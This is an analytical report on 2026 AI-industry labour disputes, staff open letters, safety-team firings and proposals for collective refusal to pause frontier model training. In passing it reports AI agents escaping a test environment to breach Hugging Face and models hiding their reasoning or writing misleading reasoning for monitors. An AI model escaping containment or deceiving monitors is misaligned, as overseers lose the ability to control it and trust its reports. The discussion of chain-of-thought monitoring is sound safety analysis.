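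The unions were dissatisfied with the talks, which a CWU official accused management of treating as a box-ticking exercise. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google said it had acted in good faith from the start, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On 1 December, seven months after the unions asked for recognition, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that 1,200 London staff would vote soon, so the unions had not yet won it.

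Another union, Prospect, reached an agreement in November that lets it speak to Google's employees across Britain about the benefits of joining (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). This access falls well short of union recognition.

The research strikes don't seem to have happened, at least on any significant scale. In May the staff were only considering them, and no public report has described one since. At the end of October Liguori said, "We should have gone on strike this year." A small strike could have gone unnoticed, as its planners intended, but it would then have given managers no reason to change their minds.

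### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June, saying he could not do any more work once Google had signed. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October because he thought Google had too little oversight of how the military used its models. Liguori's last day was 20 October. These departures were spread over more than four months, which gave Google time to adjust to each one, although Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* groups them together.

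Liguori had used machine learning to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. She had no military task to decline, so she could withhold work only by stopping something she thought useful. Many specialists are in the same position. They object to what a customer does with the company's models, but their own work is several steps away from it.

She stayed for a year to organise colleagues and concluded that petitions were not enough. "We should have stopped working," she said. She may have been right, but it is unclear how many would have joined her. By her account, most of her colleagues supported limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance but were divided over other military uses. Many accepted the argument that the West has to defend itself against Russia and China. A strike against all military work would therefore have started with less support than one demanding only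 those two limits.

Fear was another obstacle. In IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Liguori says people were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. Google told the BBC that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, and that it reviews every public-sector contract against its AI principles and acceptable-use rules. Vesti.bg's *Служители на Google напускат в знак на протест срещу договорите на компанията* (2026) carries the statement at length. According to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, Google is also disputing a claim by a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin that it unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel.

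### Counting protests and refusals

These disputes are well known, and less publicized ones might have ended differently. Abdalla counted worker actions at Google and Microsoft more systematically by searching an archive of US newspapers for reports of them from the 1980s to 22 March 2025. The search found 11,859 articles. Two people read the 1,201 whose titles looked relevant and kept 154, which described 153 separate actions.

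Of the 153 actions, the most common kinds were anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, with 33 of each, followed by lawsuits, with 25. These three kinds make up about 59% of the total, and none involves withholding work. The rest include public protests and resignations. Only 22 actions concerned war or Palestine, while 43 were about pay, benefits or employment status.

Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Companies may have discouraged them by punishing protesters, or newspapers may have lost interest, and the data are not enough to separate the two effects. Press reports also undercount refusals, because an engineer who quietly turns down a task rarely makes the news. Only about 40% of the actions also appear in another database of collective action in technology, so both probably miss many. The count covers only two companies and ends before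 the disputes of 2026.

### Why 2018 ended differently

Staff refusing to work doesn't explain why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026. In both years, most objectors signed letters, a few resigned, and very few refused a task. The 2018 petition had over 4,000 signatures, compared with about 600 on the April 2026 letter, which may have made managers more worried about what staff would do next.

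Contract size probably isn't the main reason either. In 2018 Google withdrew its bid for a $10 billion contract, far more than the $200 million that Anthropic risked in 2026. A bid is easier to give up than income, since Google might have lost anyway, but the company still gave up a chance at a very large contract.

Protests at Google didn't stop the military from getting what it wanted in either case, partly because rival suppliers were available. Palantir took over Maven, and OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all made classified agreements in 2026. This doesn't explain why Google's own decision changed, although managers may find it harder to turn down work when all their main competitors have accepted it.

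Government pressure is a better explanation. In 2018, Google could give up Maven without losing much else. By April 2026, it had seen what happened to Anthropic. A company that refused the Pentagon could now lose much more than the contract, because the government might discourage other customers from dealing with it. Turner had warned senior colleagues that Google would give in, partly because it had many other government contracts and faced antitrust cases.

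But this pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Google had already started to change. It kept Nimbus despite the 2024 protests and dropped its promise on weapons a year before the ultimatum to Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, defended dropping the promise by arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values might not win. In 2018, staff could embarrass managers by pointing out that military work conflicted with the company's self-image. That argument is much weaker against managers who now believe that working with governments is right.

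Current and former employees told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. That is plausible for most of Google's staff, but top researchers could still move easily. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Google DeepMind’* reports that two senior AI researchers left Google for its main rivals within a week in June 2026. But most of those rivals had signed similar agreements, so someone who left Google over military work had few possible employers that would satisfy the objection. Turner did not join another AI company.

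Google's readiness to dismiss people probably affected what staff did more than how managers responded. In 2024 it fired people who had protested against Nimbus, mostly through sit-ins, according to Google. Hundreds of others still signed letters in 2026. Staff may have concluded from the dismissals that signing was fairly safe but going further was not. That could explain why so few people withheld work, but managers were still free to listen to the letters and decided not to.

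The most likely explanation is that giving in to staff became more damaging to Google, while the harm staff could threaten did not grow to match. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from making controversial projects too damaging to continue. In 2018 a large petition and a few resignations were apparently enough to do that. By 2026 the government could make refusing the work more damaging still, so staff would have needed to threaten the loss of something Google could not easily do without.

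Google's AI staff may still have one specific task to refuse. Under the April agreement, Google must help adjust its models' safety settings and filters when the government asks. If only a few employees have the knowledge and security clearance to do this, they could delay a change they thought dangerous. But outsiders would probably never hear about such a refusal, and Google could start training replacements before it happened.

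## Have AI staff changed how frontier models are built and released?

AI staff have plainly overpowered the people in charge of a frontier developer only once, in November 2023, when nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days. No staff seem to have pressed as hard to stop a model. Staff became far more outspoken in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that year, but there is little evidence that the protests caused the pauses.

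### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Microsoft, which had a large stake in OpenAI's commercial arm, got about a minute's notice, according to the website Neuron Makers. Greg Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman but wanted to keep as president, quit the same day. Three senior researchers resigned that night.

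Over the weekend investors and OpenAI executives pressed the directors to change their minds. Talks stalled over who would control the board, and on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees began signing a letter that called the board "not capable of overseeing OpenAI". They threatened to join the Microsoft lab unless Altman and Brockman came back. Neuron Makers gives more than 700 signatures from a staff of about 770, while Allwork.Space (2023) gives over 730, which would be about 95%.

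Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too, although he sat on the board and had sided with the directors who removed Altman. As a milder remedy, Shear promised to reform the management team and to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to find out what had led to the dismissal (Fortune, 2023). But Altman was back five days after the board removed him, and very few of the signers had to leave.

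### Why the threat worked

Fortune (2023) attributes the outcome to the threat of a brain drain and to Nadella, who guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. With that guarantee, an engineer who walked out risked very little and could expect to keep the same colleagues, which matters to people who are much more productive together.

The job offer also took away the board's best reason to hold firm. The directors ran a non-profit whose duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, so in principle they could have let the company shrink or even collapse if they thought that better than giving in. But the staff would then have built much the same models at Microsoft, where the board would have had no say.

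Many employees also held a financial stake in OpenAI that would have lost much of its value if the company had fallen apart, so even those who cared little about Altman had a reason to want him back. It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with loyalty, or with the awkwardness of being one of the few dozen who had not signed.

The demand was also very easy to meet. The directors could reinstate Altman with a vote, and would mostly be giving up their own authority. If they refused, the company could lose nearly its whole workforce. The staff also had the support of OpenAI's executives and main investors, which workers in a dispute rarely have.

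In the clearest show of staff power at a frontier developer, employees defeated a board that was meant to check the company's executives, and restored Altman after the directors had lost trust in him. The directors had accused him of a lack of candour, not of building something dangerous, and they may have handled the dismissal badly.

Staff who refused to build a dangerous model would have few of the same advantages. Microsoft offered the jobs because it wanted the work to continue, but a competitor would have little reason to hire a team that won't train models. The employees' financial stake would discourage refusal rather than encourage it, since a long pause would probably lower the value of their shares. Making a model safe would also take longer than reinstating a chief executive, which a board can do in an evening.

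### A letter that commits nobody to stop

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A week later 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatures.

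*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, argues that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the means of slowing down exist before anyone decides whether to use them.

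Nobody who signed the letter promised to stop work, then or later. The letter doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praises this restraint because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether the time to slow down has come. That probably brought in many signatures, but it also makes the total a very poor measure of how many people would refuse work.

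The signers weren't defying their employers either. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and both companies endorsed the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Because managers had helped write the statement, it posed little threat to them, though it may have helped them in Washington as evidence that the people closest to the technology were worried.

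Some signers wanted more than the common text. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Jasmine Wang, then on OpenAI's safety team, later put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. That share is far smaller than the 95% at OpenAI in 2023, and the signers made a far weaker commitment. But the share among researchers may be a good deal higher, because the companies also employ many people in sales, law and other work with no direct bearing on training.

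### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He said incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had increased his fears, but that his decision to resign had mostly been gradual and emotional.

The reaction of Coxon's colleagues was more unusual than his resignation. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke up, and a former OpenAI employee announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Unlike the exits that backfired in Hirschman's examples, Coxon's departure seems to have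 led his colleagues to speak out more, at least for a time.

Six people told the Times that some AI workers were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. There is no sign that any of these workers refused to work in the meantime. In a meeting that week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him.

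Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's resignation, so the resignation may well have affected its timing. The resignation is very unlikely to explain Amodei's position, because three months earlier, on 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

The executives' answer also shows how little one company's staff could win by persuasion. An executive who sincerely wants a joint slowdown can agree fully with the staff's complaint and still continue training. Altman offered to slow down jointly with other developers, which he could not do alone. The companies feared that such an agreement might break antitrust law, two people told the Times. Chinese competitors might also catch up, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

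### A cancelled donation

OpenAI's staff won one clear concession in 2026, though it didn't directly concern building models. Brockman, who had returned as president after the revolt, and his wife Anna had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". They paid half, and in September the New York Times reported that they had backed out of the rest. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

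*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal Slack messages. According to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), engineers and researchers had warned that the donation was hurting OpenAI's reputation and might drive talented people to Anthropic, which had a stricter approach to safety. Their market power made this a threat without anyone organising a walkout, because a company competing for scarce researchers has to worry even about people leaving one at a time.

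Brockman also had good reasons to agree. He could do it alone and immediately, and it saved him $25 million. The group kept his first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm. In October it was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the donation was personal.

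### Researchers and regulation

Staff with an offer from a more careful competitor can use it to support a demand about safety. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI companies' chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. The threat to leave is weaker over the pace of training, as it was over military work, because competitors are doing much the same thing.

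Curi reports that researchers and other employees at OpenAI also claimed to have helped move the company from resisting new regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late in the process, a California bill on independent audits. A company spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said that what OpenAI saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

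Both explanations come from people who would like them to be true. People close to the companies gave Curi a third, that executives had adapted to a public backlash and tried to influence rules that seemed inevitable. Researchers may have pressed a company that was already changing its position. Support for an audit law could still affect how developers build models more than any concession about donations, because a law would bind companies whose staff never objected.

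Some people in Washington believed the researchers had power, and resented it. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was no longer a leader on policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Officials complained that AI companies went back and forth between supporting and opposing proposals. Curi also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, so Amodei's staff may have influenced his refusal of the Pentagon's terms more than the public record shows.

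### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October OpenAI fired Wang and two other members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been trying to persuade the company to keep its models open to inspection, and none had refused to work.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. People or other programs can read it to catch plans to break the rules. Balesni and Korbak led an influential 2025 paper arguing that developers should keep this reasoning readable. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

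On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and investigators suspected that three of its researchers had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The investigators asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

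OpenAI says it dismissed the safety team members for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give its specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

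The researchers deny giving confidential information to outsiders and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach with Greenblatt's help. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the stated reason in her case was opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened the message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

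Outsiders can't settle this dispute. An employer may have legal or security reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, but without those details, OpenAI's account is almost impossible to check.

The three researchers' rare expertise in a subject that OpenAI itself called important didn't protect them. Staff had got the chief executive reinstated in five days in 2023, but they didn't do the same for the researchers. Although Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", no strike or mass resignation seems to have followed.

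Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote in a letter to the board that OpenAI's communication about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. According to Wang, the company's leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI later announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

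### Why the companies paused

Several frontier models were delayed or temporarily unavailable in 2026, and developers interrupted some training and testing. Fortune (2026) describes two cases in which the US government intervened. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own measures in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a delay at Anthropic. The table lists the reasons that decision-makers gave or reporters found.

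| What stopped or slipped | Who decided | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training, summer | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach, according to Altman |
| Work on Astra outside high-security systems, August | OpenAI | Early evidence of critical cyber capabilities |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | More time to meet its safety standards |
| Pretraining of a recent Claude model | Anthropic | More time for security |
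| Some tests that gave models internet access | Anthropic | Stricter rules for testing |
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, several weeks | US government | Export controls |
| Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | US government | Capabilities like those of the restricted Anthropic models |

Pressure from staff does not appear in the last column. Its absence isn't conclusive, because managers would probably rather credit a test result than admit that employees forced a pause. But other evidence supports the same conclusion.

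The Hugging Face breach alarmed managers and staff at the same time. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do. Protests and pauses would therefore have appeared together in the summer of 2026 even if neither had affected the other.

The most plausible case of staff influence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after the wave of requests for a pause that followed Coxon's resignation. No report connects that decision to the requests, and on 17 November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use. OpenAI seems to have wanted time to fix particular problems, and had not accepted the general case for stopping.

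Better evidence would be a demand for a particular pause, backed by a threat, and a decision that the incidents and test results alone could not explain. There were demands in September, but no such threat or decision has come to light.

Staff did influence the pauses by doing their jobs. OpenAI's researchers read the agents' chains of thought to work out how the breach had happened, and others ran the tests that suggested Astra might be dangerous. Without this work, managers would have known much less about what to pause. This is closer to Belfield's idea of experts persuading decision-makers than to experts withholding their expertise.

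It is also hard to separate the staff from the management. On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit on the most powerful AI systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. Altman promoted the proposal as the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, although it committed no company to stop. Pachocki is both a researcher with rare knowledge and one of the executives whom other researchers were trying to persuade. If OpenAI adopts such a limit, staff and management will both have some claim to the credit.

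The companies have also made it easier for managers to stop work themselves. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has introduced a system called Control Room that lets it track the computing jobs models run inside the company and halt them quickly.

### Whether to train at all

By late November the arguments inside the companies had moved beyond individual releases. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some researchers thought they could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

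Mills's sources were anonymous, so it is unclear how many people held each view. Outsiders also can't examine the models. But a division like this makes joint refusal much less likely to work. At the hypothetical developer with 40 key staff, any 11 of whom can run the main system, half of them could refuse and the remaining 20 could still run it.

Employees might find it easier to agree on keeping the strongest models inside the company. Some already favour this, and the company could still earn money from products based on weaker ones. But people would still use the strongest models, perhaps to speed up the research that produces the next ones. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff who refused only to help with a public release might prevent it but leave much of the danger they feared, and the public would know even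 less about it.

Multiple employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and researchers feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even when this was costly. Staff who distrusted these assurances had a reason to refuse to continue, but Mills describes them as debating rather than refusing.

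There seems to be no documented case of staff jointly stopping work on a frontier model. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI came closest in scale, but it aimed to keep the company's team together and working. The research strikes that DeepMind staff considered would have been closer in purpose, had they gone ahead. Smaller refusals may have gone unreported. For example, if five engineers had declined to start a training run until somebody fixed a security problem, and their manager had agreed to wait a week, the company could truthfully have described the result as a delay for more security.

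## How can staff act together when each risks a job by acting alone?

Suppose a researcher thinks her employer should stop training stronger models until it can control the ones it has. She will receive $4 million in shares if she stays for three more years. If she alone refuses to work on the next model, she puts the chance of dismissal at 50%, so refusing has an expected cost of $2 million. It would also achieve little, because a colleague could take over her work. If 100 people refuse with her, she puts the chance of dismissal at 2%. The expected cost falls to $80,000, and the company might have to wait. The figures are made up, but they illustrate why someone who sincerely wants a stoppage might keep working.

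When employees can sell their shares matters as well as how large their stake is. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document a US company submits before listing its shares, by late October 2026. An employee who hopes to sell shares next year has a good reason to keep her job until then, and she may find it easier to refuse once she has sold them.

Some staff who lose their jobs could also lose the right to stay in the country. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI talent in the US was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Many of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Refusal might also damage a researcher's reputation, since other developers may not want to hire someone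 known for stopping work.

Staff can also be tempted to let others stop work, because those who keep working still get paid and also benefit if the stoppage makes the world safer.

### Hidden preferences

Our researcher's decision depends on how many colleagues would join her, which she may not know. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described "preference falsification", in which people misrepresent what they want because they expect disapproval for saying it. If enough people do this, each can believe she is nearly alone when most of the others agree with her. Kuran used the idea to explain why almost nobody foresaw the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe.

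Something similar seems to have happened at AI companies. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a former colleague wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said people had been "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist". The blogger Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that interviews about the risk of extinction tend to feature former employees. He thinks cultural pressure discourages current staff from taking part and that some also lack permission.

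The worry predates 2026. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Most respondents presumably did not work at frontier developers, but the survey makes it less likely that staff there only began to worry in 2026.

Preference falsification can also make support look larger than it is. When nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, an employee who didn't care who ran the company had a reason to sign anyway. If most of a team is visibly worried about AI, a member who thinks the danger is exaggerated might keep quiet.

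### A crowd of one hundred

Even if everyone's views were known, small differences between people could decide whether a group acts, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins in.

In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins. Two people are now acting, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

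If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people, so nobody would follow. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer would probably conclude that the first crowd was angry and the second was content apart from one eccentric, although their members are almost identical.

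The second crowd would also act if just one more person in it decided to act regardless of the others. Two people would then be acting, so the two with thresholds of 2 would join, followed by everyone else.

The same person can have different thresholds for different acts. A researcher might sign a letter once ten colleagues have signed it, but refuse to work only if two hundred would refuse with her. This is another reason the number of signatures on an open letter is a poor guide to how many people would stop work.

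In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a public letter about the technology's risks, as The Spokesman-Review reported. They wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later. Concern had probably grown, but signing had also become much safer, because executives signed too. Fortune lists Dario Amodei among them. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names.

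A letter signed by staff can help people who are considering a refusal, because it gives them some idea of how many colleagues share their concern. It would help more if signers also said what they would do about it.

Public resignations are harder to fit into the model, because someone who resigns has acted but can no longer be one of the hundred employees who refuse together. A resignation can, however, lead other people to speak out one after another, as Coxon's did. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he suggested other researchers take "this moment to call for different conditions". Robert O'Callahan later resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

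10News' *AI safety shake-up* describes researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026, but those earlier resignations set off nothing comparable. The Hugging Face breach and the July letter may have lowered many people's thresholds by September. But this kind of explanation is too easy to make with the threshold model, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance and almost any outcome will fit some set of them.

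### A pledge that binds only if enough people sign

If the difficulty is that nobody wants to go first, one remedy is for everybody to go at once. A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only after a stated number of others have made it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes one for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. It would work like this:

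1. Organisers survey staff to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what puts them off.
2. If enough people seem willing, the organisers open a secure website. Each signer promises to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every listed developer sign.
3. Signers give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers keep the names sealed.
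4. The website shows how many people have signed at each developer, under labels such as "Org. A" so that outsiders can't tell which is which.
5. When every developer has *N* signers, the pledge takes effect and the organisers publish the names.
6. The signers then stop. They can take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open. Its inspiration is the scientists' appeal not to create mirror bacteria.

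All 100 people in Granovetter's second crowd would act if they signed a pledge that took effect at 100 signatures, because each would be joined by 99 others, which is enough for even the most cautious. The running totals also show staff how many colleagues are willing to act, without revealing who they are.

But the totals could also discourage people from signing. If the website shows 12 signatures after a month, a worried employee may conclude that her colleagues are satisfied, when most of them are waiting for the number to rise. The employer can also see the totals and would have time to prepare.

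The organisers would need to confirm where each signer works without alerting the employer. The obvious check is a message to a work email address, but according to the proposal there is probably no way to do this without risk. The organisers would also hold a list of the people most willing to stop work, which the companies might badly want to see. Even the survey probably needs approval from an ethics board, so a university or similar institution would have to take part.

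Signing together makes dismissal less likely but doesn't rule it out, and some staff couldn't go without pay for *K* months. A hardship fund could replace their wages, but it is unlikely to replace a multimillion-dollar stake in the company.

Researchers in China would take greater risks, since they may face more government scrutiny and penalties beyond losing a job. The proposal's author asks whether a version without them would be worthwhile. That depends on how far the developers left out are behind the leaders. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need help from staff at xAI. A three-month stoppage might work without staff at the trailing companies, which would spend much of that time catching up.

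Reaching *N* also doesn't mean a company has to stop, since the people who didn't sign may still be able to run its main system. A hundred signatures from people in other jobs wouldn't affect that system.

### Why total support is not enough

Suppose five developers take part and the pledge needs *N* = 100 signatures at each. It attracts 400 at one developer, 300 at another, and 150, 120 and 60 at the remaining three. The total is 1,030, more than twice the minimum of 500, but nobody stops work at any of the five because one developer is 40 signatures short.

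The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* were just as uneven. Of the first 1,134, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That leaves 18 for all other employers combined, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If those signatures had been pledges and *N* had been 50, at least three of the seven developers would have fallen short. The comparison is a little unfair, since the letter was addressed to the US government and may not have circulated much in China.

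The organisers could count all the signatures together instead. In the example, the pledge would then take effect with 530 signatures to spare, but the fifth company would lose only 60 people while its competitors lost hundreds. Many people at the other four might not have signed on those terms, because counting each company separately, which makes the pledge likely to fail, also persuades cautious people to sign.

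Perhaps staff shouldn't wait for everyone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) favours a limited pause by companies, in which one developer stops training first, moves its people to safety work and products, and resumes if no competitor follows. He argues that agreements to pause only if others do are not necessarily easier to get, because a company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing. Staff at one developer could similarly stop work for, say, two weeks and invite staff at the others to join. They would lose less if nobody did, though two weeks of lost work might not worry their employer much.

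### Pledges that people don't keep

The proposal lets people withdraw their pledges, and says they should if they leave the company. Denying them this would be hard, since circumstances change over months. But it means support can disappear just when it is about to matter.

Signing is cheap while the pledge looks unlikely to take effect. If keeping the pledge would cost someone $500,000 and she thinks there is a 1% chance she will have to, the expected cost of signing is $5,000. When the last company reaches 95 signatures, that chance might be 80%, which raises the expected cost to $400,000, and some people who signed earlier will withdraw.

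Others may stay on the list but break their word. Suppose 100 people at a company have signed, and 20 of them come to work as usual on the first morning. The promise still binds the other 80, because it depended on how many people signed, not on how many stopped work. But some of the 80 signed because they expected 100 people to stop, so they may go back too, and their return may lead others to follow, as in Granovetter's cascade in reverse.

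Publishing the names gives signers a reason to keep their word, though it may be hard to tell who has. A signer who still comes to the office may say she now does only safety research, and outsiders can't easily check. The organisers could hold a one-day stoppage first, which would show them roughly how many people act when asked. Each participant would lose much less than *K* months.

The proposal's author thinks that even a failed pledge would help, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that the government therefore can't leave safety to the industry. But officials could just as easily conclude that the researchers were never very worried.

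### The organising under way

The main group for worried staff is the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced two days after Coxon resigned. Its stated aims are to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked staff who stayed in their jobs to consider "how to use your leverage in staying", according to The Irish Times. By November the coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into what else it could do.

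That month the blogger Scott Alexander argued that staff should form bodies resembling unions. These would not need an official vote or the word "union", and could be called something like the "OpenAI Research Council". He thinks a small group is enough to start with, because a company will want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threaten to leave. He also makes several claims about what US law would protect, but his case depends on them less than it would elsewhere, because he expects the scarcity of such researchers to give them most of their leverage.

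Part of Alexander's proposal is to link staff at competing companies. Suppose OpenAI's leaders tell researchers to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. The researchers object, and the leaders answer that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI does not. The OpenAI group then asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether staff there would strike over the same design. If the answer is yes, OpenAI's managers lose their best argument for building it.

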